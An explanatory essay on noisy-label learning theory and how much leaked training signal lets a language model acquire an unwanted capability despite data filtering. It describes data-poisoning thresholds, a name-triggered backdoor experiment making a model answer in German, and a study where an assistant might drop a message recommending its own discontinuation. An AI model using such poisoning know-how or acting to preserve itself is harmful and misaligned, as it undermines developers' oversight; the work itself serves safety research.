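# Noisy-label theory and the amount of training signal a model needs to acquire an unwanted capability

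## Label noise, unwanted capabilities and the question of minimum signal

Label noise means training targets that differ from what the correct rule would give. Almost every dataset contains some, such as a cat tagged as a dog or a web page that names the wrong city as a capital. Since the 1980s, learning theorists have worked out how many examples a learner needs to find the right rule despite such errors. Developers of large language models now face a similar question when they try to keep some capabilities out of their models by excluding the relevant text from the training data. Some of that text gets through, and the question is how much of it a model needs to learn the capability anyway.

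The question matters because training data is the main thing developers control. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that most methods for aligning AI systems (getting them to try to do what people want) work by changing the data that a model effectively trains on, and that developers need a much deeper understanding of how data shapes a model to use these methods safely. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measure how long withholding data delays a capability and how much data a model needs to acquire it later, using models of chess, molecules and web text, among others.

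### From examples to weights

A training example pairs an input with a label, the answer that the learner should give. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) uses the example of a picture labelled "cat" or "dog". In *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, Servedio (2025) describes a child with a picture book and an adult who tells the child which of the animals are dogs. The child has to learn a rule that also works for animals outside the book, which requires some regularity in the labels. Servedio notes that if a fair coin decided every label, the child could not learn a useful predictor. The noise rate η is the probability that a given label is wrong, so with two classes, coin-flip labels have a noise rate of 0.5.

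A language model also trains on pairs of inputs and labels. The input is a stretch of text, and the label is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The text supplies the labels, so nobody has to write them. A document of 1,000 tokens gives roughly 1,000 examples.

The model itself is a neural network, in effect a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. For each input x it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, −log p(y | x), is large when the model gave little probability to the token y that actually came next. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and a gradient step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Training software usually averages the gradients of many examples, a batch, before it takes the step. In the simplest form:

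w_new = w_old − r · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

B is the number of examples in the batch, g₁ to g_B are their gradients, and r sets the size of the step. Each example's gradient therefore has a weight of 1/B in one step. Its effect on the model's parameters can last if the other examples' gradients don't change those parameters, but it can vanish if they change them in the opposite direction.

Developers usually train a language model in three stages. Pretraining comes first and uses the most data, up to trillions of tokens over weeks or months, to give the model broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as questions paired with good answers. The third stage, reinforcement learning, has no fixed labels. The model writes its own attempts, a human rater or an automatic check scores them with a reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts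 more probable. Errors differ by stage and include false or hazardous documents in pretraining, bad demonstrations in fine-tuning, and graders that reward the wrong thing in reinforcement learning.

### Kinds of label noise

Theorists sort noise by what the chance of an error depends on. Under uniform noise every label has the same chance of being wrong. An annotator whose finger slips on one picture in ten, whatever the picture shows, produces noise of this kind. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, showed that a learner can then pick the rule that agrees with the most examples, provided the errors affect fewer than half of them on average. Diochnos sets out the reason in a short calculation. Take a rule that is truly wrong on a fraction R of inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label when the label is right and the rule wrong, or when the label is wrong and the rule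 right, so its rate of disagreement is

(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R.

At a noise rate of η = 0.4, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the labels, and a rule that errs on 10% of inputs disagrees with 42%. The perfect rule still matches the labels more often, but the gap is two percentage points instead of the ten it would be with clean labels, so detecting it takes more examples.

In class-dependent noise, the error rate depends on the true label. Annotators might mislabel wolves as huskies more often than the reverse. With two classes, the usual condition, according to Diochnos, is that the two error rates sum to less than 1, so one of them may exceed a half. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a version with many classes, in which a true label is more likely to turn into one particular wrong label than into the others. Such consistent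 errors are more troublesome than scattered ones because a model can learn them as a competing rule.

Input-dependent noise varies with the individual case, so a blurred photograph is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats this as the better model of real annotation mistakes. It is probably also the better model of a data filter's mistakes, since a hazardous passage inside an otherwise harmless document is easier to miss than a hazardous manual whose title states its subject.

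Malicious noise comes from an adversary. In the milder form, the adversary can change only the labels of randomly selected examples, as when a hostile annotator labels a random tenth of the pictures. In the harsher form, the adversary can replace the whole example, both picture and label. Diochnos reproduces a proof by Kearns and Li that no learner can then guarantee an error rate below ε once the adversary controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the data. For an error rate of 5%, that fraction is about 4.8%. Diochnos reserves the word "poisoning" for attackers who have a budget and choose which examples to corrupt.

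### When the clean signal is the unwanted one

In most of this work, people want the model to learn the clean labels, so a theorem showing that learners can tolerate a lot of noise is good news. That tolerance becomes a problem when the clean labels teach an unwanted capability, because the model may learn it even from very noisy data.

Suppose a developer filters a pretraining corpus to remove documents on a hazardous subject, such as a branch of virology with uses in weapons. The filter catches 49,000 of these documents and misses 1,000, which remain in a filtered corpus of 100 million. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a real hazardous-biology classifier with the same catch rate, 98%, though more than half of what that classifier flags is harmless.

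Shilov and colleagues call text on the unwanted subject forget data and everything else retain data, and they treat hazardous documents that slip through the filter as label noise. This is correct for the filter, which wrongly labelled those documents harmless. During training, however, the 1,000 missed documents are the consistent examples, and the other 99,999,000 act as the noise. A missed textbook chapter gives correct answers, and largely the same ones as the next missed chapter, so each pushes the model towards the same knowledge. Any result showing that learners cope well with noise is therefore a reason to worry that the model could still learn the unwanted subject.

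Noisy-label theory fits this problem imperfectly because classical noise gives a wrong answer to the question being learned, as when a picture of a cat is labelled "dog". A recipe or a football report does not answer a question about viruses at all. Text that answers the same kind of question differently is probably a small part of an ordinary corpus. Some of the rest may even help the model learn the capability. Marosi and Antal found that chess models learn a good deal about how to respond to a check from moves in other positions.

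### Count, share and margin

Three easily confused quantities describe how strong the signal is. The signal count is the absolute number of consistent examples, which is 1,000 documents in the virology case. The signal share s is that number as a fraction of all the training data, which is 0.001% in the same case. Some experiments use a dilution ratio α, the number of noisy examples added for each clean one. It is equivalent to the share, because s = 1/(1 + α). The virology corpus has an α of 99,999.

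The margin is calculated only on inputs where the behaviour shows. It is the frequency of the consistent answer minus the frequency of its strongest rival, among all the answers that the training data gives to the same kind of input. If 300 of the missed documents answer a question about a virus correctly, and 200 popular articles elsewhere in the corpus repeat a common mistake, the margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A positive margin does not require a majority. An answer with a frequency of 40% leads by 30 points if the other 60% is split evenly among six mistakes, but trails by 20 points if the other 60% all repeats one mistake.

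Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) formalize this idea in *Label Noise*. To calculate "relative signal strength", they divide the top answer's lead over each rival in the noisy data by its lead over the same rival in the clean data, and take the smallest ratio. If the clean answer is always B, and the noisy data has A, B and C with frequencies 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the relative signal strength is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3. If the noise makes a different answer the most frequent, the strength is zero, and collecting more data of the same kind does not recover the right answer.

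A few changes to the virology corpus show how far the quantities can come apart.

| Change to the corpus | Signal count | Signal share | Margin on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.2 |
| Ten times as much text from the same sources, same filter | 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.2 |
| 900 million extra documents on unrelated subjects | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.2 |
| 400 extra articles that repeat the common mistake | 1,000 | 0.001% | −0.33 |

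If the threshold depends on the number of unwanted examples, a developer who trains on ten times as much data with an equally good filter has a worse problem. If it depends on their share of the corpus, scaling up is harmless, and padding the corpus with unrelated text is a defence. If it depends on the margin, 400 well-aimed articles have more effect than 900 million stray ones.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) point out in *Homeopathic Learning* that research on data poisoning has mostly measured poisoned examples as a share of the training data. Their own experiments suggest that neither share nor count is enough to predict whether a model will learn the unwanted behaviour. They told a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German.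 The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users, which reduced the share of Michael's lists from 100% to under 5%. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German on 72% of tests that mentioned Michael and on none of those that did not. The name is a trigger, a feature of the input on which the learned behaviour depends.

### New skills and new inclinations

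The term "unwanted capability" covers both skills, which are things a model can do if prompted, and inclinations, more often called propensities, which are things it tends to do. For example, knowing how to grow the virus is a skill, while offering the instructions to anyone who hints at an interest is a propensity.

The German experiment concerns an inclination. Qwen3-8B could already write German, and the lists of numbers contained no German words, so the training can only have changed when the model used the language. Clarke and colleagues got a similar result with bird names. They fine-tuned models on obsolete nineteenth-century names for a user called "Michael", which served as the trigger, and on current names for other users. The models then began to answer Michael's unrelated questions in a nineteenth-century persona. They must already have known how people wrote in 1838, since the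 bird names can hardly have taught them that.

Inclinations also have to be measured differently. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, put 23 language models into 11 staged situations. In one, an assistant picks out important workplace messages for a chief executive, and one message recommends discontinuing the assistant. Leaving out a message takes no special ability, so there is little point in asking whether a model can do it. The researchers measured how often models did such things and how the rate changed with the circumstances. They compared rates by their odds, and on that scale a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. The scale has no point at which a model has "learned" the behaviour, so somebody has to choose a rate that counts. For a model that handles millions of requests, even 1% may be far too high.

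It can be hard to tell whether a model lacks a skill or lacks the tendency to use it. Marosi and Antal trained a chess model with 64 million weights without ever using replies to check as training targets. In positions where the king was in check, the model put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the threat. But its most probable legal reply matched the move played in the game in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. One reading is that the model had most of the skill but lacked the tendency to use it.

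An inclination probably needs fewer examples than a skill. "Answer Michael in German" is a short instruction, whereas a laboratory protocol contains dozens of separate facts that a model has to learn. The chess result complicates this, because a model may already have part of a skill that looks new. In both cases the concern is structured behaviour, which follows a rule and extends to new inputs. A model has acquired a capability when it can answer questions that none of the 1,000 missed documents raises, rather than just recite one it has memorised. Which of the three quantities, count, share or margin, sets the threshold for such behaviour, and is it the same one for skills and inclinations? A thousand documents might be far too few to teach a model the virology, yet more than enough to make a model that already knows it more willing to discuss it.

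## How many examples a learner needs when labels are wrong

Learning theorists answer this question within probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner succeeds if it nearly always finds a nearly right rule. The target error τ is the largest fraction of new inputs the rule may get wrong, and the failure probability δ is the chance that an unlucky set of training examples leads the learner to a worse rule. Angluin and Laird, in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, give the example of a trainee customs official who learns to spot smugglers by searching every traveller for a while. If the official may misjudge up to 20% of later travellers, and the employer wants to be 98% sure that one training period is enough, then τ = 0.2 and δ = 0.02. The later travellers must come from the same mix as those in the training period, but that mix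 can be anything.

With clean labels the calculation is short. Suppose there are N candidate rules, one of them right, and the learner keeps any rule that agrees with all m of its examples. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction τ of inputs survives one random example with a probability below 1 − τ, and survives all m with a probability below (1 − τ)^m, which is at most e^(−τm). There are fewer than N such rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below N·e^(−τm). This falls to δ when

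m = ln(N/δ) / τ.

For about a million candidate rules (N = 2^20), a target error of 5% and a failure probability of 1%, m is about 370.

A single wrong label can ruin this procedure. The right rule then disagrees with one of the examples, and the learner throws it out.

### The inverse-square law

Angluin and Laird's method keeps the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The right rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, and any unacceptable rule disagrees with at least η + (1 − 2η)τ, so the learner has to detect a gap of τ(1 − 2η). At η = 0.45 and τ = 0.05, the gap is half a percentage point.

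The learner observes only frequencies in a finite sample, which scatter around these rates. For a yes-or-no outcome with a probability near one half, the typical deviation over m examples is about 0.5/√m. With 10,000 examples, this deviation is as large as the gap in the example above. Because independent deviations only partly cancel, the scatter shrinks with the square root of m, and the learner needs four times as many examples to halve it. If noise makes the gap ten times smaller, the learner needs a hundred times as many examples to detect it equally well. This square relationship produces the factor 1/(1 − 2η)².

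To get an actual sample size, the learner has to be safe against all N rules at once. Diochnos sets out the steps. Suppose every rule's observed disagreement lies within half the gap, ξ = τ(1 − 2η)/2, of its true value. Then no unacceptable rule can look better than the right one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the chance that m independent yes-or-no outcomes average out ξ or more away from the true rate is at most 2e^(−2mξ²). For N rules, the chance of at least one such miss is at most N times as large. Setting that total equal to δ and solving for m gives Angluin and Laird's bound:

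m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (τ²(1 − 2η)²)

With the same N, τ and δ as before, it works out as follows.

| Noise rate η | 1 − 2η | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15,300 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 61,300 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 383,000 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 1.53 million |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 38.3 million |

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. Going from a million rules to a trillion raises the requirement by 72%, whereas going from 45% noise to 49% raises it 25-fold. The learner doesn't need to know the noise rate η in advance. In Angluin and Laird's procedure, the learner guesses that η is below 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, drawing a larger sample each time, and stops when the best rule's rate of disagreement with the labels falls clearly below the guess. The extra examples for this also grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)².

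A neural network can represent infinitely many rules, so ln N has no meaning for it. Theorists replace it with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. But if a network is big enough to fit any labels on its training inputs, d is at least as large as the training set, and the bound guarantees nothing. The absolute numbers in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how many examples a language model needs. The dependence on noise is more likely to apply to language models, because it comes from the shrinking gap and not from how the rules are counted.

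### Could a cleverer learner do better?

The formula partly overestimates the number of examples needed. At η = 0 it gives 15,300 where the simpler argument needed 370, mostly because the proof uses a factor of 1/τ² where 1/τ would be enough. Angluin and Laird note that Laird had already found a sharper bound without the extra factor. At τ = 0.05 that factor is 20, so removing it reduces the 1.53 million examples at 45% noise to about 77,000, up to a constant factor.

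*Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* (Gentile and Helmbold, 1998) proves by counting information that the noise factor cannot be reduced. In a simplified version of the argument, identifying one rule among 2^20 takes 20 bits. A clean yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, so 20 perfectly chosen questions might be enough. A label with a 45% chance of being wrong supplies at most 0.0072 bits, so the same task takes at least about 2,800 labels. When η is close to one half, a label supplies approximately (1 − 2η)²/(2 ln 2) bits, which gives the same squared factor as counting disagreements.

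Random examples are worse than chosen questions, because most of them concern inputs on which the remaining candidates agree. That brings in a further factor of 1/τ. For several common families of rules, including rectangles and half-spaces (rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary), Gentile and Helmbold's lower bound is proportional to

d · ln(1/τ) / (τ(1 − 2η)²),

provided the noise rate is not close to zero. They show that an upper bound based on Laird's analysis matches it as τ becomes small. No learner, however much computing power it has, can escape the inverse square in general.

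### Learning from averages

These results describe how much information the data contains, but finding the rule may still take too long. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is NP-hard (no known method does it quickly in all cases), even for rules as simple as "all of these features are present", so practical learners need another way to cope with noise.

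Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, identified a broad class of learners that can be made to tolerate random label errors efficiently. In the statistical query model, the learner never sees an individual example. It can only query how often some property holds among labelled examples, such as how often pointed ears occur together with the label "dog", and each answer is accurate to within a tolerance t. Kearns proved that any family of rules that can be learned efficiently this way can also be learned efficiently from randomly mislabelled examples, at any noise rate below one half.

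Random noise distorts an average in a predictable way. Suppose 40% of pictures show pointed ears and 30% of those are dogs, so the true answer to the query "what fraction of pictures show a dog with pointed ears?" is 12%. At a noise rate η of 0.45, the label "dog" appears on 48% of the pointed-ear pictures (0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.7), so the observed answer is 19.2%. Given η, a learner can subtract the part due to noise, 0.45 × 40% = 18%, and divide the remaining 1.2% by 1 − 2η = 0.1 to recover 12%. The division also multiplies any sampling error by ten, so the observed frequency has to be ten times as accurate as the final answer, which requires a hundred times as many examples. Kearns's sample size accordingly contains the term 1/(t(1 − 2η))², where t is the error allowed in the answer.

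Neural networks also learn from averages, since the batch gradient described in the previous section is an average over labelled examples. In a large batch, the random errors mostly cancel. With two classes, the part of the gradient that depends on the true labels remains, multiplied by 1 − 2η. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect ordinary training to tolerate a lot of noise. The analogy with statistical queries is loose, though, because a network that passes over the same examples many times can respond to peculiarities of individual examples that a statistical query would hide.

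Kearns's theorem also leaves out some rules, notably parity (whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is odd), which can be learned efficiently from clean examples but not from statistical queries. Even where the theorem applies, learning efficiently can require more examples. For half-spaces with a clear margin around the boundary, Wang, Zarifis and their co-authors found that a number of noisy examples proportional to 1/τ is enough in principle, but their lower bounds suggest that efficient algorithms need 1/τ². Laird's saving may therefore be unavailable to some learners that have to finish in a reasonable time.

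### From total data to signal count

For an unwanted capability, the interesting number is how many consistent examples the data must contain. Suppose that a share s of the examples on some yes-or-no question carry the right answer, and coin flips decide the others. Half the coin flips come out right by luck, so the noise rate is η = (1 − s)/2, and therefore 1 − 2η = s. The total data must then grow as 1/s². The consistent examples are a fraction s of that total, so their number must grow as

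s × 1/s² = 1/s.

In the worked example, a learner with undiluted data needs 15,300 consistent examples. At a signal share of 10%, it needs 153,000 among 1.53 million examples, and at 1%, it needs 1.53 million among 153 million. The learner succeeds once the signal count multiplied by the signal share passes a fixed value, so neither quantity is a threshold on its own. Training on ten times as much data with the same filter raises the product tenfold, and adding nine coin-flip answers for every existing example lowers it tenfold.

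In this theory, the number of signal examples a learner needs grows as 1/s only when the other data contradicts the signal, as coin flips on the same question do. Unrelated data leaves the number unchanged. Suppose virus questions make up 0.001% of all inputs and every label is correct. A learner can be certain of getting 95% of the virus questions right only if its overall error is below 0.05 × 0.00001, or one in two million, since all its mistakes might fall on viruses. Putting that error into the clean-label formula gives about 37 million examples in total, of which 0.001%, or 370, concern viruses. The learner would need the same 370 if the corpus contained only virology.

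The theory's prediction depends mainly on how much of a corpus acts as contradicting data, which the theory itself cannot determine. The filtered corpus in the previous section has 1,000 missed virology documents among 100 million. If every other document acted as a coin flip, the number of missed documents times their share of the corpus would be 0.01, more than a million times short of the 15,300 in the worked example. If instead the only contradicting data on a particular question were 200 articles with a common mistake, against 300 documents with the right answer, the answer would be nearly certain. When 500 documents are drawn independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that the wrong answer gets a majority is below one in 20,000. However, one question is much less than a capability, and real documents are not independent draws because they copy from each other.

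### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, a learner can tolerate a noise rate above one half, because the wrong labels divide among several rivals. If there are K classes and noise spreads evenly over the K − 1 wrong ones, the right label still leads as long as 1 − η > η/(K − 1), which is the same as

η < (K − 1)/K.

With ten classes and errors spread evenly among the wrong labels, the right label remains the most common until 90% of labels are wrong. At 80% noise, it appears 20% of the time and each wrong label about 9%. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens, so evenly spread noise would have to affect more than 99.99% of its labels to hide the right one. Real errors in text are far less evenly spread.

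Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that some neural networks can reach this limit with no special treatment of the noise. If p is the probability of a class given the input in clean data, its probability in the noisy data is

q = η/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · p.

Below the noise limit, the number multiplying p is positive, so the classes keep their order and the most probable noisy label is also the most probable clean one. To show that the network learns the noisy probabilities, the proof relies on universal consistency, which means that a learner's estimates converge to the true probabilities as the data grows, whatever those probabilities are. Other researchers had established this property for certain networks, both with fewer weights than examples and with more, under conditions on how they are trained. The result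 applies as the amount of data goes to infinity, so it gives no sample size, and nobody has shown that a large language model meets the conditions. Image classifiers do come close to the predicted noise limit in experiments.

The limit is much lower when wrong labels are concentrated. If every wrong label for one class falls on the same other class, the limit returns to 50%, however many classes there are.

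### Noise that depends on the input

In Massart noise, the simplest model of input-dependent noise, the noise rate varies from input to input but never exceeds some maximum η_max below one half. The earlier sample size still holds with η_max in place of η. A wrong label counts equally against two rules on inputs where they agree. Where they differ, the right rule matches at least a fraction 1 − η_max of the labels, so the gap is still at least τ(1 − 2η_max). The same argument covers an adversary who may choose whether to flip the labels of randomly selected examples but cannot change the inputs. Diochnos shows that learning against such an adversary requires no more examples than learning with plain random noise.

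A learner can choose the wrong rule even when the *average* noise rate is below one half. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, a and b, that both belong to the category the learner has to recognise. Input a makes up 10% of the data and has a noise rate of 60%, while b makes up 90% and has a noise rate of 48%. The right rule disagrees with the labels 49.2% of the time, which is the average noise rate. A rule that wrongly excludes a disagrees only 47.2% of the time, so more data makes a learner that minimises disagreements more likely to choose the wrong rule.

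Jabbari, Holte and Zilles (2012), in *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models*, state that if two different rules produce the same distribution of examples after noise, no learner can tell them apart with any number of examples. In the worst case, the learner's error is then at least half the fraction of inputs on which the two rules differ.

Relative signal strength, which the previous section introduced as the smallest ratio between the top answer's lead in the noisy data and in the clean data, turns these cases into one scale. Zhu and colleagues let κ stand for a minimum level of it and suppose that all but a fraction β of inputs exceed that level. They prove that a learner which ignores the noise and simply fits the labels has an error, beyond the best achievable, of at most about

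β + (1/κ)·√(d/n),

where n is the number of examples and d is a many-class version of the VC dimension, and they leave out logarithmic factors. More data shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first. To hold the second term steady as κ falls, n must grow as 1/κ², which is the inverse-square law again, with κ in the place of 1 − 2η. For uniform noise over K classes, κ is the number that multiplies p in the formula above. Ten classes with 80% noise give κ = 1/9 and call for about 81 times as many examples as clean labels would.

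Zhu and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no method that sees only the noisy labels can do much better in the worst case. They present this as a benefit to practitioners, who can skip elaborate noise corrections. But it is a problem for a developer who relies on noise to protect against an unwanted capability, because it suggests that ordinary training, which doesn't correct for noise, may learn nearly as well as any method could. This requires a model that can represent the best rule for the noisy data.

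### Adversarial noise

A learner can tolerate much less error when an adversary can replace whole examples. Kearns and Li note in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% error in the data, which follows from the previous section's limit of τ/(1 + τ) on the fraction of replaced examples. By comparison, random noise at 45% only slows learning.

The proof needs only two inputs. A common one, u, makes up 1 − τ of the data and a rare one, v, makes up τ. Two candidate rules agree about u and disagree about v, so a learner that picks the wrong rule has an error of τ. Whenever the adversary can replace an example, it inserts v with the wrong label. If it replaces a fraction η of the data, v appears with its right label at a rate of (1 − η)τ and with its wrong label at a rate of η. These rates are equal when η = τ/(1 + τ). The data then looks the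 same whichever rule is true, so more examples don't help the learner choose between them.

Just below the limit, learning is possible but takes many examples. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner whose noise rate is Δ below the limit needs at least on the order of τ/Δ² + d/Δ examples, so the lower bound again includes the inverse square of that distance. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes a similar limit as well known in several adversarial models, where the noise rate is essentially the lowest error any learner can achieve.

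Tolerance of random noise also depends on whether the learner sees both positive and negative examples. Kearns and Li considered a learner that receives only examples labeled positive, a few of which are actually negatives included at random. For most families of rules, the tolerable noise rate then drops from one half to the same τ/(1 + τ), because the learner has no negative examples to compare the mislabeled ones with.

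A developer who wants to keep a model from learning a subject is in the position of Kearns and Li's adversary, which needs few false examples because it puts them all on the rare input whose label is in dispute. If virology makes up 0.001% of a corpus, by the same reasoning false answers making up about another 0.001% could keep the model from learning it, whereas the same number of random errors spread across the whole corpus would have little effect. But the proof covers only one input with two possible answers. A real subject has thousands of questions, and the developer would need a consistent false answer to each. The method would also fail if the model had another way to work out which answers are true.

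## Why neural networks can learn from mostly wrong labels

The theorems describe learners that find the best rule for their data. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find a useful rule when most labels are wrong. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) tested whether it does in image classifiers, using standard training with no correction for noise.

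Earlier experimenters usually corrupted some of the labels in a fixed dataset, so more noise also meant fewer correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues kept all the clean examples and, for each one, added α randomly labelled examples, where α is the dilution ratio. Some random labels are correct by chance, so with ten classes and α = 100, about 11 of every 101 labels are correct, and each of the nine wrong labels appears about 10 times.

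| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 100 | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 10 | over 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5 | over 70% |

The ImageNet figure is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five most probable. Larger networks generally handled noisy labels better. On MNIST at α = 100, a perceptron (a network with a single layer of weights) reached 40% accuracy, while a four-layer convolutional network, a design suited to images, reached 91%.

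### How random errors cancel

Suppose an untrained network computes a score for each of the ten digits and turns the scores into probabilities, which all start at 0.1. If it is trained on a picture of a 3 labeled "3" with the usual cross-entropy loss, the training step pushes the score for 3 up by an amount proportional to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and pushes each of the other scores down by 0.1. If the label is "7" instead, the score for 7 goes up by 0.9 and the score for 3 goes down by 0.1. Ten copies of the picture, each with a different label, therefore push the score for 3 up by 0.9 once and down by 0.1 nine times, which adds up to zero. Adding one correctly labeled copy pushes the score for 3 up by 0.9. With 100 of these noisy copies for each clean one (α = 100), the average push on the right answer is 0.9/101, or about 0.009, and the average push on every wrong answer is slightly negative.

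In a real batch, the pictures differ and the random labels aren't spread evenly across the classes, so their pushes don't fully cancel. In a batch of B examples with a signal share of s, the consistent pushes add up in proportion to sB, while the leftover from the random ones grows only as √B. Their ratio grows as s√B, so to keep it steady as s falls, the batch has to grow as 1/s², in line with the inverse-square law. Rolnick and colleagues mostly used batches of 128, which at α = 100 contain on average only 1.3 clean examples.

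Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, measured how gradients from corrupted examples cancel at the start of training. They compared the gradients of single examples by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Clean examples had an average similarity of 0.52 to each other, and corrupted examples 0.001. With half the data corrupted, doubling the batch from four to eight examples made the combined clean gradient 1.9 times as long and the combined corrupted gradient 1.45 times as long, close to the expected 2 and √2. The 0.52 may be too high for what documents on one rare subject teach about that subject, because early in training a language model mostly learns things that nearly all text shares, such as which words are common.

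Rolnick and colleagues varied the batch size from 32 to 256 on MNIST and found that larger batches gave better accuracy under noise. Smaller steps can also help, because errors that don't cancel within one batch can still cancel over many batches if no single step moves the weights too far. On CIFAR-10, the best learning rate (the step size r) fell as noise rose, and training became unstable at the rate that worked best on clean data. Developers of language models already use batches of hundreds of thousands of tokens or more for reasons unrelated to label noise, and these large batches probably also make their models better at picking up weak but consistent signals.

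### What the network learns in the limit

Rolnick and colleagues also worked out what happens with an infinitely large batch, where the cancellation is perfect. If ŷ_k is the network's probability for class k, m is the number of classes and ⟨ ⟩ means an average over all inputs, the loss becomes

H_α = − (1/(1+α)) · ⟨log ŷ_right⟩ − (α/(m(1+α))) · Σ_k ⟨log ŷ_k⟩.

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean labels multiplied by the signal share. Its gradient has the same direction as the gradient without noise and 1/(1+α) times the length. The second term comes from the random labels. It is smallest when the network gives all classes equal probability, so it makes the network less confident without favouring any wrong answer. When Rolnick and colleagues trained a network on clean data with this formula as its loss, accuracy did not fall as α increased.

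They conclude that noise shrinks the true gradient without changing its direction. This is exactly true at the start of training if the network gives every digit the same probability. Later, the noisy labels pull the network back towards equal probabilities, and the loss is lowest when its probabilities match the label frequencies. At α = 100, a perfectly trained network gives the right digit a probability of 10.9% and each wrong digit 9.9%. This small lead is enough for perfect accuracy, because accuracy counts only the most probable answer.

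But a language model usually samples its answers according to their probabilities. If the digit classifier did the same, it would be right only 11% of the time. Peng and Jin's image generators, trained to draw a picture for a given class name, show the difference. On clean CIFAR-10 data, 94% of their pictures matched the name, but only 41% did after Peng and Jin added one mislabelled picture for every correct one. Half the training pictures under each name then showed something else, so simply reproducing the training frequencies would already lower the match rate to about 47%. Peng and Jin instead attribute the fall to how little information a class name gives a generator.

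Diluting the training data with contradicting examples can make an unwanted behaviour rare in a model's output without preventing the model from learning it well. A user might then still get the behaviour by asking repeatedly or by making the model always give its most probable answer.

### Testing the inverse-square law

Rolnick and colleagues also varied the number of clean examples, which allows a rough test of the theory. The relative signal strength in their data is 1/(1+α), so the inverse-square law predicts that the total number of examples needed grows as (1+α)² and the number of clean ones as 1+α. The figures below are for 90% accuracy on MNIST.

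| | Clean labels needed | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| α = 10 | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| α = 50 | 10,000 | 510,000 |
| Observed growth | 5-fold | 23-fold |
| Predicted growth | 51/11 ≈ 4.6-fold | (51/11)² ≈ 21.5-fold |

An exponent of 2 fits well, and 2.05 would fit exactly. The close agreement may be partly luck, because it rests on two rounded thresholds for one dataset. Most of the 510,000 examples were also repeats of the same pictures with new random labels, but a smaller check with fresh pictures gave essentially the same accuracy.

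Extra data made little difference beyond the threshold. This may explain why Peng and Jin found that adding one wrong label per correct one reduced accuracy from 65% to 46% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but left it at about 74% on the full dataset of 1.28 million images. They trained longer on the noisy data to keep the exposure to correct labels constant.

### Which noise does harm

Real mistakes are rarely uniform. In a second experiment, on MNIST with α = 20, Rolnick and colleagues tested noise that favors one wrong label. With uniform noise at that ratio, the right label appears on 14.3% of examples and each wrong one on 9.5%. They raised the share of one wrong label in steps until it was as common as the right one. In separate versions, the favored label was the digit most often confused with the right one, the digit least often confused with it, and a random digit. In all three,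 accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two labels were nearly tied.

A network with fewer correctly labelled examples would presumably have failed at a lower proportion of wrong labels, because it takes more examples to detect a smaller lead of the correct label over the wrong ones. Peng and Jin report that a classifier's accuracy fell catastrophically when the mislabelling was systematic, such as labelling wolves as huskies, but not when the errors were random.

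In a third experiment, Rolnick and colleagues varied the source of the noisy pictures. Mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures did the most damage to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, did about half as much. White noise (pictures of random pixels) with random labels did no appreciable damage at any ratio of noisy to clean examples they tried.

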